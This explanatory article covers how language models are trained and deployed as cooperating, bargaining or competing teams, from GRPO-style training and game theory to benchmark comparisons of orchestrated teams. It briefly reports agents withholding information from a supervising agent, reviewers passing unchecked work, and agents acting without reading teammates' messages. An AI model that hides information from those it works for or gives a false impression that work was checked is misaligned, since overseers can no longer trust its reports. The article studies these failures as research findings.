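# How language models learn to cooperate, negotiate and compete with one another

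## What does it mean for language models to learn in a shared environment?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers mostly train each model alone, giving it a single prompt and scoring its answer. Reinforcement learning uses such scores to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers also place several models in one environment, where the text one model writes changes what the others read or the scores they receive, and let them learn to work together, bargain or compete. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its aim as finding optimal decision rules for "two or more artificial agents interacting in a shared environment".

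### Two models write one program

In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a small open model, with about three billion parameters, programming tasks to solve together. One copy writes a helper function, the other writes the main function, and neither sees the other's code. The system then joins the two pieces and tests the result. One task asks for a function that takes a number n and two values, x and y, and returns x if n is prime and y otherwise. In a good solution, the helper checks whether n is prime, and the main function calls the helper and picks x or y.

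Each copy is an *agent*, a language model that repeatedly reads an observation and responds with a message or an action. The *observation* here is a prompt containing the task and the agent's role. The main agent's prompt mentions a helper function but doesn't describe what it does. The *action* is the code that the agent writes. Both agents receive the same *reward*, a score for the finished program. Liu and colleagues award points in levels, first for defining both functions properly, then for valid syntax, then for the share of tests passed, and finally as a bonus if the main function makes real use of the helper. A program that fails badly at one level earns nothing from later levels.

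An agent's *policy* is the rule, stored in the model's weights, that gives the probability of each possible response to what the agent has read so far. Training changes the policy. A *rollout* is the record of one complete run, from the prompts to the final reward.

Most work on language models treats a whole response as one action, although each token could equally be called an action, because the reward usually arrives only once the response is complete, as *Back to Basics* (2024) points out. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. If each token is an action, the agent picks from a limited vocabulary at each step but has to take a very large number of steps, and a score for half a line of code would mean little. Treating each response as an action shortens an episode to one or a few turns, but the number of possible actions is astronomical. They chose responses and say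 that the best choice is still open.

### How one model learns from a group of attempts

To learn from a reward of 0.75, a training method has to know whether 0.75 is good for this prompt. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of those attempts becomes the baseline. The *advantage* of an attempt is how far it beat or missed the baseline:

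Aₖ = rₖ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

where rₖ is the reward of attempt k and G is the number of attempts. Suppose a single model writes the whole prime-number program four times, and the reward is simply the share of tests passed. The mean is 0.5.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
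| 4 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.26 |

Training then adjusts the weights so that attempts 1 and 2 become more likely and attempts 3 and 4 less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the good lines in attempt 4. The original method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

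The last column divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step in the original method that many later versions leave out. If eight attempts are marked right or wrong and split four to four, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If they split seven to one, it is about 0.33, so the division triples them. Prompts where almost all attempts get the same result therefore gain weight relative to prompts where the results are evenly split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains this distortion with the same seven-to-one split. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls it a difficulty bias and also identifies a length bias, in which averaging over the tokens of each response gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes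 nothing, so one variant of the method discards such groups (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

The same method works for two agents with little change. For each prompt, one agent writes a group of helper functions and the other writes a group of main functions, which are paired in order. Each pair gets one reward, and subtracting the group mean gives the pair's advantage. Each agent uses that advantage to adjust the probability of the function it wrote. Liu and colleagues use this method without dividing by the group's standard deviation. There are other variants for training a team of language models on one shared reward. When agents earn separate rewards, each computes its advantages from its own rewards.

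### Markov games and partial views

The general mathematical description of several agents in one environment is the *Markov game*. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, define it by a set of states, the actions open to each agent in each state, a reward function for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a distribution over starting states. Agent i tries to maximise

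Jᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is the state, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a is the list of all the agents' actions. Agent i's reward depends on the whole list, although it controls only one entry.

If all the agents have the same reward function and each sees only part of the state, the problem is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. This is the standard model of a team. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that each agent must act on its own history of observations and actions, so the probability of a joint action is a product of separate policies:

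π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The two programmers fit this exactly. Neither can condition its code on what the other is writing.

Partial views make the problem much harder. Computing the best policy for a single decision-maker who sees the full state takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, while a Dec-POMDP takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Amato knows of no method that is guaranteed to learn the best joint policy from experience alone, so in practice researchers accept good policies that may not be the best.

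In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) analyse teams of agents that write successive parts of one answer, such as a plan, a solution and a check. Each agent reads everything written before its turn. Su and Wu show that if the parts are independent, the hardest part determines how many training samples the team needs, but if later parts depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the team loses much of its advantage over a single model.

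### When interests differ

A shared reward is one extreme, and the *zero-sum* game is the other. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero. With two players, one side's gain is therefore the other's loss, and neither can gain by cooperating. Most bargaining and trade fall between these extremes. In these *mixed-motive* settings, the agents can gain together, but each also wants something at the others' expense.

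Piche and colleagues give a real example. Crawlers collecting training data for language models competed to download code from small hosting sites, and their combined traffic knocked some of the sites offline. Each crawler gained by downloading faster, but once a site went down, none of them could download anything from it. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all are selfish.

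The textbook case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

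| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

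Repeating the game changes which strategies score best, because a player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known such strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits it, in one variant or another, with winning almost every computer tournament of the repeated game. Over a hundred rounds against tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 5 + 99 = 104 points, and one who always cooperates earns 300. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points in the round of the defection (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next (0 instead of 3). With these payoffs, cooperating throughout is the best reply to tit for tat as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three.

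Repetition makes reciprocity possible but does not guarantee it. If both players know which round is the last, defection is the better move in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even in an endless game, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating alone with a constant defector.

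In the *stag hunt* the obstacle is trust. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and earns each, say, 4 points. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes for stag alone gets nothing. Nobody is tempted to betray a partner who hunts stag, because 4 is more than 3. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and with these numbers stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 75% sure that the other will hunt stag too.

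### Why learning together is hard

When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others update. This problem is called *non-stationarity*, and it breaks standard reinforcement learning's assumption that the environment stays fixed. Suppose the main agent has learned to expect True or False from the helper, and an update then teaches the helper to return a list of factors. The main agent's code now fails, although its own policy hasn't changed. Amato notes that if the other agents stayed fixed, the problem would reduce to ordinary single-agent learning. Some methods do have the agents take turns learning, but this requires someone to enforce the order.

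*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent, or each step, contributed to a result. Each of the four attempts in the table above can be read as a pair of functions. If the helper wrote the same correct prime test in attempts 1 and 4, but the main function in attempt 4 was broken, training would make that prime test more likely because of attempt 1 and less likely because of attempt 4, and the two updates would cancel. This noise averages out with enough rollouts, but rollouts take a lot of compute. The overall outcome doesn't show which local decision caused it, and Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, regard this as a main reason why language-model agents struggle to improve their coordination by themselves.

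Learning can also settle on a poor outcome, because many games have several stable outcomes, some of them bad for everyone. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) name selecting among these outcomes as a central difficulty, alongside non-stationarity. The difficulty remains even when agents share a reward. For example, a helper function that returns True for primes and one that returns True for non-primes can each be half of a perfect program, but only if the main function follows the same convention. Amato reports that in the shared-reward case, policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, converge under mild assumptions, but only to a *local* optimum, a point that no small change improves but that may still be a poor convention.

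A designer can also create a bad equilibrium by accident. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a team gets a reward of 10 if both members choose action A, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer instead rewards the members separately. If both choose A, each gets 5. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 6 and the one who chose A gets 1. Each member now does better by choosing B when the other chooses A. If neither member randomizes, the stable outcomes are the two in which they choose differently, and the team's total is 7 instead of 10.

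Nearly all of this theory comes from work on lookup tables and small neural networks that began with no knowledge. As Piche and colleagues recount, Sandholm and Crites found in 1996 that small networks trained on their own rewards drifted towards constant defection. In 2018 an algorithm named LOLA learned tit for tat by modelling how its opponent learns, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Whether self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without being exploited is now a research question for language models too. The field also inherited the practice of using information during training, such as the other agents' rewards, that no agent will have afterwards. Unlike the early networks, language models have already been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and towards human-like social norms. Amato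 thinks the old difficulties remain for such agents. That seems right as a default, but a result from small networks is only a hypothesis about language models until someone tests it on them.

### Three things called learning

Papers on groups of language models use "learn" for processes that store what is learned in different places. Training by reward changes the *weights*. Liu and colleagues trained their programmer agents for 1,500 steps in the single-turn version, and the agents bring what they gained to every new task, even when they start with an empty context.

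*In-context learning* does not change a model's weights. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes it as handling new tasks by interpreting contextual cues "without explicit retraining". For example, an agent might read that its partner defected in the first two rounds and then defect in the third. Deleting the record of those rounds removes this adaptation, so deletion is a simple way to test whether an agent learned in context or through changes to its weights.

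Training can produce in-context learning. Weis and colleagues trained small networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and was given no information about which kind of opponent it faced. Over many weight updates, it learned to work this out from the opponent's moves and settle on a good reply within a single hundred-round game.

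*Selection and copying* act on a population of agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents took turns giving away part of a resource, and each recipient got double what the donor gave up. The better-scoring half survived to the next generation, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Only text passed between generations, and the models' weights did not change.

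Strategies can change across generations even without selection, so a change alone does not show that selection caused it. Each newcomer rewrites what it reads, and if the model tends to rewrite strategies in one direction, the population will drift that way regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot rule this out, and adds a neutral condition without selection as a control for its own experiment. If the population changes just as much in that condition, selection was not the cause.

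## When does a team of prompted models beat a single one, and why do such teams fail?

The simplest way to make a team of language models is to give each one a prompt describing its role and pass messages between them, without training them to work together. A *prompted team* like this is the natural baseline for multi-agent training. There is little reason to train a team if prompting alone produces a good one, or to use a team at all if a single model does better than both prompted and trained teams.

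### From fixed roles to orchestrators

The best-known early frameworks date from 2023. In CAMEL, one model plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out, and their opening prompts include an instruction not to swap roles. AutoGen, from Microsoft, lets any number of agents converse, some of which can run code or ask a person a question. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design and an engineer writes code from the design, with each role handing a document to the next. ChatDev takes a project through design, coding and testing, and at each stage two roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, talk until they agree. In debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, with no division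 of labour.

Fixed-team designs are now mostly out of use. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from fixed teams to an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task, creates other agents to do the parts and combines their results. Anthropic added a related design to its coding product with Claude Opus 4.6, according to heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams*. The blogger akillness, summarising the documentation, describes a lead agent and teammates that have separate contexts, share a task list and can message one another directly. Some research still uses fixed roles. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, pairs a solver with a tester and adds an approver that can send work back to either.

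The early frameworks encouraged the belief that more agents are better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, attribute this belief partly to the tests that researchers used. Most were single questions with no environment to act in, and a team can answer such questions by voting. If five agents are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of them will be right 99% of the time. But if a task has five steps, each done by a different one of these agents, and one error ruins the result, the team succeeds 59% of the time, the same as one agent doing all five steps.

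Even the gain from voting is smaller in practice, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also doesn't require models to talk to each other. Kim and colleagues cite work by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat *self-consistency*, where one model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used.

### One task through an orchestrator

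In an example from Kim and colleagues' records, a single agent was given the sort of question about a planned merger that a junior financial analyst might get. It searched the news, then company filings, and then spent five more turns following leads one after another without searching broadly enough.

An orchestrator begins by splitting the question among workers. In Gao and colleagues' formal description, it specifies a role, a model, the tools allowed and the text to read for each worker it creates. For a question about a business deal, one worker might get the regulatory filings and another the press coverage. They work at the same time, without access to each other's findings, and each sends back a summary. If the summaries give different prices for the deal, the orchestrator can send a worker back to check, or it can miss the conflict and write a wrong answer.

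If n workers each take up to k steps per round for r rounds, they make up to r × n × k model calls, and the orchestrator makes about r more. For example, three workers taking five steps in each of two rounds make 30 calls, and the orchestrator makes about two. The waiting time grows more slowly than the number of calls because the workers run in parallel, so each round takes as long as its slowest worker.

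The drawback of a team is that no agent has read everything. A single agent keeps the whole history in one context, while a team has to compress it into messages, which loses details. Kim and colleagues call this the "coordination tax". Whether a team is still worth using depends on how closely the parts of the task are related.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team usually uses more computation than one agent, and one agent would also do better with more computation. Kim and colleagues therefore gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and maximum number of iterations. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures and six benchmarks (two benchmarks had only eight models, because Anthropic had withdrawn one).

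The first architecture is a single agent. In the *independent* team, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The *centralised* team has an orchestrator. Members of the *decentralised* team discuss the task as equals over several rounds, without an orchestrator. The *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between workers. The table gives the single agent's average score on four of the benchmarks and each team's change relative to it.

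| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 0.318 | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The hybrid team did 73% better than a single agent on financial analysis and 39% worse on planning. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at fixing software issues, by 2% to 15%. On command-line tasks, the independent team did 2% better and the centralised team did 19% worse. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 problems per configuration, too few for small differences to mean much.

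The Minecraft tasks show how a team can fail by dividing work that one agent could do alone. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one worker to the recipe, a second to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own worker, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The other two jobs produced messages that used up the budget. Financial analysis is easier to divide, because agents can read the filings and the news in either order or at the same time.

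This fits Su and Wu's theoretical result that trained teams lose much of their advantage when the parts of a task depend on one another. They also consider rewarding each agent only for its own part of such a task. This makes learning easier, but the team is then learning to solve a problem that is not quite the intended one. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how far the new rewards differ from the original ones. The theory is about training, whereas Kim and colleagues counted tasks solved by models that had not been trained as a team, so the agreement between the two is encouraging but doesn't test the theory.

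Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less as the single agent gets better. In their regression, adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They suggest that coordination takes roughly the same effort however good the agent is, while the room for improvement shrinks. Some of the trend is arithmetic, since an agent scoring 0.349 can almost triple its score and one scoring 0.629 can gain at most 59%. But the arithmetic can't explain why teams score below the single agent.

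The 45% figure is best read as a tendency, because on office tasks the single agent scored well above it and the decentralised team still did slightly better. The regression explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it is more accurate for the more practical task of choosing an architecture, where it predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations held back from the fit. With six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of a task that doesn't divide well, since Minecraft planning, for example, has both.

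The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025. Newer models solve far more of these tasks alone. If the tendency holds, a team with the same budget as a single model should now help with fewer of them, most likely those that the best single models still fail.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that the teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. An orchestrator that checks the workers' results does seem to contain errors, but the increase in failed tasks without one is far smaller than 17 times.

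The budgets were also equal only in the cap on iterations, and actual use varied widely. Relative to the single agent, Kim and colleagues report coordination overhead of 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for the hybrid. If anything, this extra use makes the teams' losses look worse.

### How good are models at orchestrating?

To divide work sensibly, a team still needs a competent orchestrator, the model that assigns tasks to the others. Gao and colleagues tested orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types, from downloading sets of files to finding the cause of a computer failure. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer a problem itself, and part of the task was hidden from it, so it had to delegate. All the orchestrators drew their workers from the same pool of models. GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with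 43.5. The small open model Qwen3-30b came last with 25.2.

Gao and colleagues also ran each model in the worker pool on its own. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both lists, so only its two scores can be compared.

| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about many documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Searching the web to fill in a table | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Hard mathematics | 31.6 | 44.0 |
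| Downloading files | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Average of all eight types | 23.8 | 33.1 |

The largest gain makes sense because the document problems involve more than 24 texts and over 200,000 tokens on average, and a worker given a few of the texts has a much easier job than a model given all of them.

But teamwork was not the only difference between the two conditions. The team could also spend more, and Haiku could pass a problem to a model that was better at it. GPT-5-mini, for example, beat Haiku at downloading files when each worked alone. There is also no score for GPT-5.4 alone. These results show that a model can do better with a team than without one, but not whether any of these teams would beat the strongest single model at the same cost.

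A language model also graded how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Every orchestrator was weakest at combining, and the weaker models were especially bad at it. Neither spending more money nor running more workers at once reliably helped. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number, because its workers spent less time waiting or repeating one another's work.

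Orchestrators can improve without training. In a method called SwarmExp, Gao and colleagues extracted lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each worker model was good at, and put them in the orchestrator's context. Scores rose on several task types. Some developers also train the orchestrator with rewards.

### How prompted teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed catalogue of failures. They identified fourteen kinds of failure by closely analysing 150 records of teams at work, then applied these categories to a larger collection of more than 1,600. Human annotators agreed well on how to apply the categories; Kim and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The fourteen fall into three groups.

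Failures of *specification and design* include ignoring the task description, stepping out of a role, repeating finished steps and not knowing when to stop. One team was asked for a chess program that takes moves in standard chess notation, but wrote one that takes pairs of board coordinates.

Failures *between agents* happen when one agent has information that doesn't reach the agent that needs it. In one run, a supervisor told a worker to log in to a phone service with an email address. The worker read in the service's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor, and the login failed.

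*Verification* failures let bad work through. In one team building a chess game, the reviewer checked only that the code compiled, not that the program followed the rules of chess.

A single agent can make the first and third kinds of mistake, but only a team can make the second. There is only indirect evidence about which of the fourteen failures have become rarer as models have improved, because recent experiments use other tasks and count other things. Losing track of earlier conversation should be rarer now that some models can read a million tokens at once. Machine checking removes some verification failures in mathematics and in well-tested code, though that improvement comes from the checker rather than the models.

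Agents still fail when they work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents as efficient when they can treat another agent as a tool with a defined input and output, but much less capable when they must treat it as a long-lived peer with its own goals. One experiment split the facts needed for a decision among the members of a group. The groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts, according to a Chinese-language account of the research, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026). Making the agents more sceptical didn't solve the problem, because they then also rejected correct objections.

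*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that each work for a different person. Several simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order, and either each user had an agent or one agent served them all. With frontier models from three developers, the users did better as a group with a single agent in all four environments, and some teams of agents stalled as they grew.

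With the shared budget, it helped to appoint a leader and state the priorities clearly. With the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than running them again did, so bad luck did not explain all the failures. Some of these agents, running on models from late 2026, had been acting without reading messages from other agents. Ignoring another agent's input is one of the fourteen failures in the 2025 catalogue.

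### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Model developers have run much larger teams, which show what a big system can do, but it is often hard to tell how much the teamwork contributed. In one run, sixteen of Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that can compile the Linux kernel. It took about 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, according to akillness. There was no comparison run in which a single agent had the same budget, so we can't tell how much the other fifteen agents added.

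Some reports include a single agent for comparison. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.6 a corrected score of 83.7% alone and 86.6% as a team. Extra computation might explain a gain of under three points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers teams of one to a hundred agents. A team of one is the right baseline, but a hundred agents can use a hundred times the computation, so the scores need to be considered alongside the number of tokens used. One of the teams organised itself into two tiers without being told to, but learning whether this structure helps would require running similar teams with and without it.

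OpenAI has reported the largest team. In September 2026 its agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Under a smooth force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once, all able to communicate within the group. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and a machine-checked version took another 17 hours. The work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that the agents spent most of their effort on their own work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios'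 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Human researchers at OpenAI did a good deal of the organising. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After a smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a further-trained model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

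The proof is a major result, but it doesn't show how much the agents' messages helped. OpenAI also used a much stronger model, an enormous budget and human guidance, and it reports no run by a single agent or by agents that couldn't communicate. A single agent would be an impractical comparison, because at 100 tokens a second it would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. A more informative comparison would be another 10,000 agents with the same model, prompts and budget, but no messages.

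Anthropic made a roughly similar comparison on a smaller scale, using agents to search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one condition, 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, shared a forum where they could review one another's findings. In the other, agents worked separately on assigned sections of the code. Another agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. 冷眸 reports that, with Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million output tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

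The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents did. But around half of the flaws it found were outside the sections that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those sections, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage therefore came largely from being free to choose where to search, and agents that don't communicate could be given the same freedom.

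The two approaches found different flaws, with only 12 on both lists. The larger group missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. The group's members gradually specialised and built their own tools, while the separate agents worked through their sections more thoroughly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* accepts that the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token, but expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where one agent can use an exploit that another has posted.

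## How is a team of language models trained on one shared reward?

The models in a prompted team have had plenty of training in answering questions, but little or none in using a teammate's half-finished work. Reinforcement learning could teach them this. The simplest way would be to train one model at a time with fixed partners, which avoids non-stationarity. The case for training the whole team at once depends on what a model learns from a fixed partner.

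### Why train the agents together?

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, make this case with a small game. Two agents work on a question for several turns. In each turn, an agent can collaborate by contributing an exploratory idea or partial solution, or work alone using a conventional method. Working alone is more likely to produce a right answer immediately, so it earns a higher reward (R_ind) than collaborating (R_col). But once both agents have collaborated in enough turns, they can combine their ideas, and each earns an even higher reward (R_syn) from then on.

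In the simplest version, there are two turns and a single turn of joint collaboration is enough. Collaborating in the last turn never pays, so only the first choice matters. Suppose R_syn is 1, R_ind is 0.6 and R_col is 0.3. An agent that works alone in both turns earns 1.2. One that collaborates first earns 1.3 if its partner also collaborates and 0.9 if not. If the partner is fixed and collaborates with probability π, the agent should collaborate when

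(R_syn − R_ind) π ≥ R_ind − R_col

With these numbers, a model will learn to work alone if its training partner collaborates less than 75% of the time.

When both agents learn, the game is a stag hunt, and both collaborating and both working alone are stable. To predict which outcome they reach, Park and colleagues assume that the learners choose somewhat randomly and then let the randomness shrink to zero. The pair ends up collaborating if

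R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col

The main text of *MAPoRL* swaps R_ind and R_col in this expression, but the proof in its appendix gives the version above. With the numbers used so far, the right-hand side is 1.2, so two agents trained together would also end up working alone. If R_ind is 0.5 instead, the right-hand side falls to 0.9 and they collaborate. A learner with a fixed partner would then need that partner to collaborate only 40% of the time.

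The second condition holds exactly when the threshold for a fixed partner is below 50%. Training together can therefore help or hurt. If the threshold is 40% and the available partner collaborates 30% of the time, a single learner works alone but a co-trained pair collaborates. If the threshold is 75% and the partner collaborates 80% of the time, the single learner collaborates but the co-trained pair doesn't. In this model, co-training helps when partners are uncooperative and successful collaboration is highly rewarded, which is why Park and colleagues add extra rewards for collaborating successfully.

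They also solved versions with 10 and 20 turns. Against a fixed partner that collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, the best reply was mostly to avoid collaborating. Two adapting agents collaborated far more. But the fixed partner acts at random, whatever the other agent does. If success takes nine joint turns out of ten, a partner that collaborates 70% of the time will collaborate nine times in a row only about 4% of the time. A language model reads what its teammate has written, so even without training it should be a better partner than the random one.

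### Rewarding an answer for its effect on later answers

Park and colleagues then trained real models to debate. After the last turn, a majority vote decides the final answer. A separate model called a *verifier* scores each answer by estimating how likely it is to be correct. They trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, and it classified about 91% of the mathematics answers and 92% of the language answers correctly.

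The reward for an answer also includes the scores of the answers that follow it:

R = [V(own answer) + γ × V̄(next turn) + γ² × V̄(turn after that) + …] / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

V is the verifier's score, V̄ is the average score of all the agents' answers in a turn, and γ discounts later turns. Suppose an agent's second-turn answer scores only 0.4, but it contains a useful step, and the two agents' answers in the third and final turn average 0.8. With γ equal to 1, the second-turn answer earns a reward of 0.6. An agent's current score counts only towards its own reward, so the reward isn't strictly shared, and the agents' interests are closely aligned but not identical.

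In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They trained two agents over three turns and tested teams of three agents. Untrained teams didn't benefit from longer discussions, while trained teams became more accurate with each turn. The improvement also carried over to a different kind of task. In the table, the trained teams were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The mathematics questions are school word problems, and the language questions are about whether a statement follows from a text.

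| Test | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Mathematics | Trained on language inference | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Language inference | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Language inference | Trained on mathematics | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

In mathematics, the trained team finishes eight points ahead of the untrained team, but almost half of that gap comes from the untrained team getting worse. The trained team answered about 57 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than it had on its first turn. In language inference, it answered about 30 more of 1,200 correctly.

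These gains seem to come from better discussion. When the trained models answered questions with no discussion to read, they scored about the same as the untrained model (in mathematics, 60.4% and 61.1% against 60.9%). Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 recorded debates, but its third-turn accuracy was 11 points lower than the untrained model's. They also tried bonuses for correcting mistakes and persuading others of correct answers, which helped only modestly.

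The paper's five experiments show that training can make discussion useful. They don't test the game's prediction that the models must learn together, because none of them compares a co-trained team with a model that learned by reinforcement learning alone.

### One return, sent to every agent

Liu and colleagues use a strictly shared reward. Their method, multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO), is the version of GRPO that trained the two programmers. Each pair of functions receives one reward, and both agents learn from the same advantage. MAGRPO also works for larger teams and for tasks with several turns. A *joint response* consists of one response from each agent. Between turns, the system adds any feedback to each agent's history, and the agents respond again. The *return* of a joint response is the reward from that turn plus the rewards from all later turns, and its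 advantage is its return minus the group's mean return.

With G joint responses in a group, the update for agent i follows

(1/G) Σ A⁽ᵍ⁾ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ⁽ᵍ⁾ | hᵢ⁽ᵍ⁾)

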